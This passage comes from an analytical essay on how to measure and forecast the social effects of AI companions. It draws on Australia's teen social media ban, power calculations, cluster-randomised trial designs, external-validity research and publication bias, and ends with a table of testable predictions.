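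These accounts also suggest that age checks can make the effects of an age limit harder to measure. One user left the platform after it asked for a face scan, for fear of hackers. If age checks drive away 18-year-olds too, the comparison group also loses companions, and the difference in companion use between the groups shrinks. It also shrinks when younger teenagers keep their access by lying about their age. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes Character.AI's enforcement as weak and reports anecdotally that young people still get in. Others may have moved to another app.

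### How weak compliance hides an effect

Since December 10, 2025, Australia has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on ten large social media platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat. Companies that don't take reasonable steps to keep them out face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but the children face no penalty.

*Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 507 Australian teenagers about four months after the ban took effect. Among 14- and 15-year-olds, whom the ban covers, 63.8 percent had used a banned platform in the past week, compared with 87.1 percent of those aged 16 to 18. If the younger group would otherwise have used the platforms at the same rate as the older one, the ban stopped about 27 percent of would-be users (23.3 ÷ 87.1). In a later version of the study, with roughly 2,000 teenagers, the figure is around 25 percent.

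Even that may be too high, because use rises with age anyway: 57 percent at 14, 68 at 15, 81 at 16, 87 at 17 and 91 at 18. Extending the trend on each side to the sixteenth birthday gives about 74 percent just below it and 79 percent just above, a jump of only 5 points. This is a rough calculation from about 230 banned teenagers and a few hundred older ones, but a regression discontinuity study would have to rely on this gap.

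The regulator's own figures also suggest a modest change. Sinha's *Most Australian under-16s' social media accounts unaffected by ban, regulator says* (2026) reports that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent in three months. FBC News' *Most Australian teens still on social media* (2026) adds that most children aged 10 to 15 were using social media as often as before. People can watch videos without an account, so counting accounts would overstate the change in use.

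Suppose that quitting social media improves a teenager's mood by 0.1 SD, and that nobody else is affected. The access effect of the ban is that figure times the change in use:

- 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.023 SD, if the whole difference between the age groups is due to the ban
- 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 SD, if only the jump at the sixteenth birthday is

Because few teenagers stopped using social media, a well-run study could find that the ban made no measurable difference to teenagers' mood, even if everyone who stopped felt better. The few who stopped are also unusual. Other teenagers see them as less popular, and they find it harder to keep up with friends, so their experience might not predict what would happen if a whole year group stopped together.

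A ban on AI companions might work better or worse than Australia's social media ban. Of the banned Australian teenagers still on social media, 52 percent gave a social reason, such as having friends there, and this would be a much weaker reason to keep using a companion. But 75 percent of the banned teenagers said getting around the rules was easy, and their methods, such as giving a false birthdate or borrowing a parent's account, also work on chatbots. Parents and friends would also find it harder to notice a teenager chatting privately with a companion than one posting on Instagram.

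### How many people a study needs

A small gap in use also makes a study enormous. For a study with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of people needed in each of two groups is

people per group = 15.68 ÷ (user effect × gap in use)²

where the user effect is in standard deviations. The 15.68 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent test, the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of success, and the 2 from comparing two groups that both vary by chance. The table assumes a user effect of 0.1 SD, about the size of the effect on loneliness in the deactivation trial.

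| Gap in companion use between the groups | Access effect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.005 SD | about 627,000 |
| 10 points | 0.01 SD | about 157,000 |
| 30 points | 0.03 SD | about 17,400 |
| 60 points | 0.06 SD | about 4,400 |
| 100 points | 0.1 SD | about 1,600 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of people a study needs. With a 5-point gap, as at the Australian age line, no ordinary survey would be large enough. Finding or creating a bigger gap is usually cheaper than recruiting more people.

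The table also assumes that each person's answer is independent of everyone else's. People in the same school or region share teachers, weather and local news, so their answers are partly alike. Surveying m people in each place multiplies the required sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between places. Suppose ρ is 0.02 and researchers survey 200 pupils per school. The multiplier is 4.98, so a 30-point gap would require about 87,000 pupils per group, or roughly 430 schools.

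This is a much bigger obstacle when comparing countries or regions. However many people researchers survey in one place, they get no more information than 1/ρ independent people would give, which here is 50. Comparing one region that has a companion app with one that doesn't would be nearly useless, even with a million responses. This is another reason to be cautious about the Italian results, though following the same programmers over time removes the lasting differences between countries.

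### Randomising schools and towns

Researchers could get a large gap and a fair comparison by assigning access themselves. In a two-stage trial, they first decide by lottery what share of people in each school or town will get a companion, then pick the individuals by a second lottery. The share might be zero in some schools and a quarter, half or three-quarters in others.

The table uses invented numbers to show what such a trial could find. Everyone who gets a companion uses it, which directly makes them 1 point less lonely. But they also go out less, which makes everyone in the school lonelier by 2 points times the share of the school that has a companion.

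| Share given a companion | Change in loneliness, those given one | Change, everyone else | Average for the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| 50% | 0 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| 75% | +0.5 | +1.5 | +0.75 |

A school becomes lonelier as more of its pupils have companions, even though the pupils who have one are 1 point less lonely than those in the same school who don't. A trial that compared only those two groups would support giving companions to everybody. To detect the school-wide harm, researchers have to compare schools where different shares of pupils have companions. They need several different shares to tell whether the harm grows steadily or speeds up once most people stay at home.

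Schools and small towns suit this design because many of a person's friends are in the same place. In the Australian survey, 86 percent of teenagers covered by the ban who thought all five of their closest friends used a banned platform had used one themselves, compared with 15 percent of those who thought none did. Bursztyn and colleagues note that part of this gap may arise because similar people become friends.

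It would be hard to justify giving thousands of 14-year-olds an AI companion to see whether it harms them. It would be better to find schools where many pupils already use one and, with their parents' consent, pay some of those users to stop for a term, varying the share from school to school. The gap in use between schools then can't exceed the share of pupils who already used companions. In the Gallup study, only a third of young people had ever used AI as a companion, so the largest gap such a trial could produce is probably 30 percentage points. The trial would also have to last long enough for pupils' grief at losing their companions to pass. Researchers could instead offer companions to adults, such as university students, and aim for a larger gap.

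A baseline survey makes either kind of trial much cheaper. If loneliness at the start correlates at 0.7 with loneliness at the end, adjusting for the starting level cuts the required sample by about half. With that adjustment and a 60-point gap, the number of schools needed in the earlier example would fall from 430 per group to about 55. That is still a large and expensive trial, but economists have run others of that size.

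Before the trial starts, participants should also keep time diaries for several days, noting whom they were with and whom they called or asked for help. The evaluation of the Australian ban shows that researchers can do this kind of preparation even when politicians set the schedule. eSafety, the online safety regulator, surveyed families in November and December 2025 and again the following March and April (*Early days, early insights*, 2026). It plans to follow more than 4,000 children and families for two years. The evaluation lacks a comparison group of Australian children of the same age whom the ban didn't cover.

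Character.AI's bankruptcy may soon provide another natural experiment. If no buyer appears by December 17, the app could close, and researchers who want to measure how losing it affects users would have to start surveying them before then.

If participants agreed to share their usage logs, researchers could tell who stopped and who moved to another app. They could also distinguish an hour of homework help at five in the afternoon from an hour of confiding at two in the morning, which a question about "using AI" lumps together. They could do this without reading the conversations, using only the time, the length and a rough automatic label for the topic.

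Companies could make such studies far easier by randomizing the order of releases that they already stage. A company that planned to give free subscriptions to students at 200 universities, for example, could draw lots instead of starting with the richest. The last universities would wait a few months longer, and until then they would serve as a comparison group, as places where hills blocked the signal did in studies of television.

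## From past media to a forecast for AI companions

Trials that randomise access to AI companions across whole schools would take years, so for now forecasters have to rely on research on television, broadband and Facebook. Statisticians have worked out when a programme's results in one place can be used to predict its effects in another, which is a simpler problem than predicting the effects of a new technology from those of older ones.

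### When a result can be carried to a new setting

Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer (2005), in *Predicting the efficacy of future training programs using past experiences*, give three reasons why a programme may work differently in a new place. The people may differ, the programme may differ even if it has the same name, and it may enrol a larger share of the population. They studied job training, but the reasons apply to media too. Javanese villagers differ from American teenagers, chatbots differ from television, and a companion that half a town uses may have different effects from one that only a few people use.

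Differences between people are the easiest to handle. A researcher who knows the effect on each kind of person can average those effects again, using the new population's mix:

effect in the new place = sum of (effect on each kind of person × that kind's share in the new place)

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call this a transport formula. In their example, someone wants to apply a trial from Los Angeles to New York, where people are older. For companions, suppose (with invented numbers) that using one makes people with plenty of company 0.14 SD lonelier and isolated people 0.06 SD less lonely. In a trial where 80 percent of participants have plenty of company, the average is

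(0.8 × 0.14) − (0.2 × 0.06) = 0.10 SD more loneliness

In a town where only 40 percent do, it is

(0.4 × 0.14) − (0.6 × 0.06) = 0.02 SD

This works only if the effect on each kind of person is the same in both places, which depends on what the researcher measured. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the formula can fail if researchers record language skill when age determines how people respond, because a New Yorker may be much older than someone in Los Angeles with the same skill. A study of companions could make the same mistake by recording who lives alone. In a university city, many who live alone are students with busy evenings, while in a shrinking village they may be widowers.

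Reweighting also gives wrong results for anything the medium itself changes, such as time with friends. A forecaster then needs to know how much companions change that time and how much that time affects loneliness. She might take the second estimate from research on older media, but she has to measure the first for companions. She also has to account for any direct effect on loneliness, since a companion may comfort people without changing how much time they spend with friends.

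These formulas assume the same exposure in both places, so they don't justify applying television's total effect to chatbots. At most, a forecaster can apply individual links in the chain, and not even those if every link might differ.

Researchers can't adjust for some differences, however large the study. Hotz and colleagues point out that if a condition is the same for everyone in the old place, data from there can't show how much it matters. Nobody in rural Java had a modern smartphone in 2003, so Olken's data can't show whether an extra television channel would still weaken savings groups whose members can message each other.

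Hotz and colleagues tested their approach on four American training programmes from the 1980s. After they adjusted for past earnings and personal characteristics, results from other locations predicted earnings fairly well for people who had worked in the previous year, but less well for people who hadn't. They assumed that a programme's size made no difference, but warn that if trainees affect one another, even a randomised trial may mislead about a larger programme. Assuming that size makes no difference is especially doubtful for AI companions, because a person's social life always involves other people.

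### How far findings travel in practice

Even the same kind of programme gives very different results from place to place. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) compared repeated evaluations of development programmes such as school meals and microfinance. According to *Generalisability*, an online guide to trial design, one study correctly predicted the direction of another study's effect 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. A simple prediction of the effect's size was typically wrong by about 249 percent. An average over several studies seems to be a better guide. *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us*, Vivalt's early account of the data, put the median gap between a study and its programme's average at a little under 50 percent.

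Some findings generalized much better than others. In an earlier version of the analysis, Vivalt (2019) could predict the direction of bed nets' effect on malaria at least 90 percent of the time, but did only slightly better than chance for most effects of microfinance. A bed net keeps mosquitoes off in any village, while a loan helps only if the borrower has something worth investing in. By the same reasoning, findings about lost sleep should generalize across media more reliably than findings about trust or family size, which depend more on local customs.

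Vivalt also found smaller effects when governments ran a programme than when academics or charities did. Results from a friendly chatbot that researchers built for an experiment may likewise be a poor guide to the effects of a commercial app.

One natural experiment has been repeated often enough to test how well such results predict effects elsewhere. Parents whose first two children happen to be the same sex are more likely to have a third, and economists use this to study how another child affects a mother's work. In *From Local to Global*, Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii repeated the analysis more than 100 times with censuses from around the world. Accounting for country-level conditions reduced prediction errors more than accounting for individual characteristics did. As studies accumulated, errors moved towards zero only when the researchers used the best-matching earlier case to predict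 each new one, and even then the errors stayed large enough to matter. For AI companions, this suggests using the older medium that most resembles them on the point in question, such as television for solitary evenings, rather than averaging across all older media.

Early results can also come from unusual places. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied letters that compared American households' energy use with their neighbours'. He used the first ten randomised trials, with 508,000 households, to predict savings in the next 101. Even after he adjusted for characteristics such as income and housing, the predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, a large error when the average saving across all 111 trials was 1.31 percent. Utilities in environmentally minded areas had joined early, and their customers responded more. Many utilities had also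 started with the heaviest users, who had the most to cut.

Trials of AI have a similar problem. The American deactivation trial recruited people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably left out those most attached to it.

More detailed data on participants would help less than one might hope. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed 680 studies from 65 sites where researchers had repeated the same 25 tests as closely as they could. Adjusting for characteristics such as age, education and politics didn't account for the differences in results between sites. But on a common scale, these unexplained differences were often smaller than the measured differences between participants, so a forecaster can use the measured differences to set her margin of error. The researchers caution that this may not hold when one study recruits students and the next middle-aged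 people. It is even less likely to hold between two different technologies.

### What publication does to the record

Forecasters mostly see published studies, and journal editors tend to favour striking results. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes attempts to repeat positive findings from 164 papers. About half succeeded, and the median effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10.

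The gap can be larger still. *Generalisability* describes DellaVigna and Linos's comparison of trials of "nudges", small changes in how people are offered a choice. Nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals, but by 1.4 points in 126 trials run by two American organisations that apply nudges in practice. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the difference to selective publication, which small samples made worse.

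Research on media may be particularly exposed to selective reporting, because most of the evidence on television and broadband comes from studies that use instrumental variables or difference-in-differences. Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2020), in *Methods Matter*, examined more than 21,000 statistical tests in 25 leading economics journals. They found the strongest signs of selective reporting in instrumental-variable studies and weaker signs in difference-in-differences studies.

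The direction of a published effect is usually more trustworthy than its size. *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism* (van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek, 2026) uses a database of about 180,000 studies to estimate how reliable a new study's result is. If the result is two to three times its standard error, there is roughly a 90 percent chance that its direction is right, but only about a 50 percent chance that an exact repeat would also be statistically significant. These figures assume that the researchers fixed their analysis in advance, which few of the older media researchers did.

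A forecaster should therefore predict an effect in the same direction as the past media effect, but smaller. The 90 percent figure applies to the original setting. Vivalt's 61 percent is closer to the forecaster's problem, but it still applies to moving a programme to a new place, not to replacing it with a different one.

### A forecaster in 2000

A forecaster in 2000 who used research on television to predict the effects of broadband would have known about the Notel study, the research on English schoolchildren in the 1950s and the time diaries of the 1960s. The table compares what she might have predicted with what researchers later found.

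| Forecast from television | Findings on broadband and internet use | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Older media lose time | Online leisure cut into traditional television | Hit |
| People sleep less | Less sleep among Spanish girls and American boys | Hit |
| Clubs lose members | Losses in Britain, none found in eastern Germany | Half |
| Adults see less of their friends | No clear effect in Britain, slightly more going out in eastern Germany | Mostly a miss |
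| No forecast about couples or births | More marriages and fewer teenage births in the United States, more births to educated women in Germany | Miss |
| No forecast about teenage girls' mental health | Worse in Spain and the United States | Miss |

Later television studies would have helped her only a little. Gentzkow's work would have led her to predict lower turnout. That prediction was right for western Germany, wrong for eastern Germany, and right for Italy only at first. The West German study of commercial television would have led her to expect slightly happier adults, but she would have had no warning about teenagers.

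This scoring is generous, because anyone who draws up the list today already knows the answers. Still, she predicted broadband's effects well where it resembled television, as another screen that filled evenings and kept people up, but badly where it did things television couldn't, such as introducing couples or letting mothers work from home.

Forecasts for AI companions based on past media are therefore most likely to be wrong about effects that depend on the companions' ability to reply, so the trials of AI conversation are a better guide to the effect on users than any study of television.

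### The forecast as a sum

A forecast for a whole community needs three numbers:

community-wide effect = (share who use companions × user effect) + (share who don't × effect on each non-user)

Suppose 30 percent of a town's adults use a companion, and it makes them 0.1 SD lonelier, about the size of the effect in the deactivation trial. If nobody else is affected, the result is

0.30 × 0.1 = 0.03 SD

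If the effect on users shrank as much as effects did in the replication project, this estimate would fall to about 0.012 SD. An effect of either size would be too small for anyone in the town to notice.

But when a user sees less of a friend, the friend also loses company. Suppose that users become lonelier only because they see less of other people, that the company they give up is spread evenly across the town, and that nobody finds a replacement. For every hour of company that users give up, somebody else loses an hour. Averaged over the town, this makes everyone another 0.03 SD lonelier. Users are then 0.13 SD lonelier and non-users 0.03 SD:

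(0.30 × 0.13) + (0.70 × 0.03) = 0.06 SD

The total is twice what a trial of scattered individuals would suggest. It would be smaller if friends found other company, and larger if going out became less appealing as fewer people did it.

The next table changes one number at a time in the simple example, where 30 percent use companions, the effect on users is 0.1 SD and there is no effect on non-users.

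| Number changed | Range | Community-wide effect | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who use companions | 10% to 50% | 0.01 to 0.05 SD | 0.04 |
| User effect | 0.01 to 0.19 SD | 0.003 to 0.057 SD | 0.054 |
| Effect on each non-user | −0.1 to +0.1 SD | −0.04 to +0.10 SD | 0.14 |

The range of shares roughly matches surveys of different age groups. The range for the effect on users is the margin of error implied by the p-value in the deactivation trial. Nobody has measured the effect on non-users, so that range is based on the assumption that they change no more than users might.

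Most of the uncertainty in this forecast comes from the effect on non-users. The town has 2.3 times as many non-users as users, so an error in the estimated effect on each non-user matters 2.3 times as much as an equal error in the effect on each user. If each non-user became 0.043 SD less lonely, that would cancel the harm to users, and a larger benefit would reverse the direction of the forecast. Researchers running a trial could reduce this uncertainty cheaply by also surveying each participant's housemates and closest friends.

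### If companions bring people together

Non-users could benefit if companions lead users to seek out more company. In the survey of student Replika users, almost three times as many said the app had encouraged their relationships as said it had displaced them. If a shy man rehearses asking a colleague to lunch and then asks her, both gain company. The earlier calculation then applies to gains instead of losses, and the community gains twice as much as the users themselves would report.

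This case depends on what was keeping people apart. A companion can help someone who lacks confidence or doesn't know what to say, but it does little for someone who could have rung a friend and chose the chatbot because it was easier.

The French and American trials suggest that, on average, the replacement of human contact outweighs its encouragement. But neither trial selected people for being shy or isolated, so whether companions complement human contact for isolated people is still an open question. In a town with many isolated people, the average effect could be close to zero or even beneficial. A trial could test this by counting the invitations participants send as well as the meetings they attend.

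Developers can also shift the balance. They could train a companion to suggest calling a friend, or to keep the user talking.

### Estimates that go out of date

By the time researchers publish a year-long study of AI companions, the models that participants used may no longer be available. For example, nobody can now repeat a study of people who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

A rough calculation shows how quickly an estimate can lose its value. The deactivation trial's estimate for loneliness has a standard error of about 0.045 SD. Suppose that changes in models and habits shift the true effect by about 0.05 SD in a typical year, up or down at random. The 0.05 is invented. The uncertainty after t years is then

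√(0.045² + 0.05² × t)

which is 0.067 SD after one year and 0.084 SD after two. After about ten months, the changes add as much uncertainty as the trial's limited sample did. Even a trial with unlimited participants would be uncertain by 0.05 SD a year later. If the true effect drifts this fast, repeating a medium-sized trial every year with the same questions is better than running one enormous trial.

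Predictions about how AI companions affect people's use of time should hold up longer than predictions about the effects of what the companions say. A new model may flatter users less or remember more about them, which could quickly change what they absorb from it. But time spent talking to any model is unavailable for other activities, and a teenager who is still typing at two in the morning loses the same sleep.

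### Predictions and what would refute them

The confidence ratings below are judgements. They are higher where AI companions share a mechanism with an earlier medium, and where a trial of AI has found the same effect.

| Mechanism | Prediction for AI companions | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement of conversation | Users call, confide in and ask favours of other people less | Moderate | People given a companion at random contact others as often as a comparison group does |
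| Displacement of other screens | Users scroll and watch less | Moderate | Phone logs show that companion time comes on top of other screen time |
| Lost sleep | Teenagers sleep less | Moderate | Blocking companions after midnight doesn't lengthen users' sleep |
| Loss of club members | Membership falls slowly | Low | After several years, clubs lose no more members in towns given companions by lottery than in other towns |
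| Loss of political news | Turnout falls slightly in local elections | Low | Voting records show no difference between people given companions at random and others |
| Absorbed norms | Users become surer of views they already hold | Moderate | Months of conversation make users less certain or move them towards opposing views |
| Meeting partners | Fewer young adults form couples | Very low | Single people given a companion go on as many first and third dates as those still waiting for one |
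| Social comparison | An hor of use harms mood less than an hour on social media | Moderate | A trial that assigns one or the other finds equal harm |
| Network externality | Going out declines gradually and recovers if companions disappear | Low | Going out collapses suddenly as use spreads, or stays low after a long shutdown |

The prediction about conversation has the most support, from the French and American trials. Support is weakest for the prediction about couples, because broadband seems to have increased marriages and no trial of AI has counted how many dates participants went on.

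A result of "no effect" refutes any of these predictions only if the study was large enough to find one.
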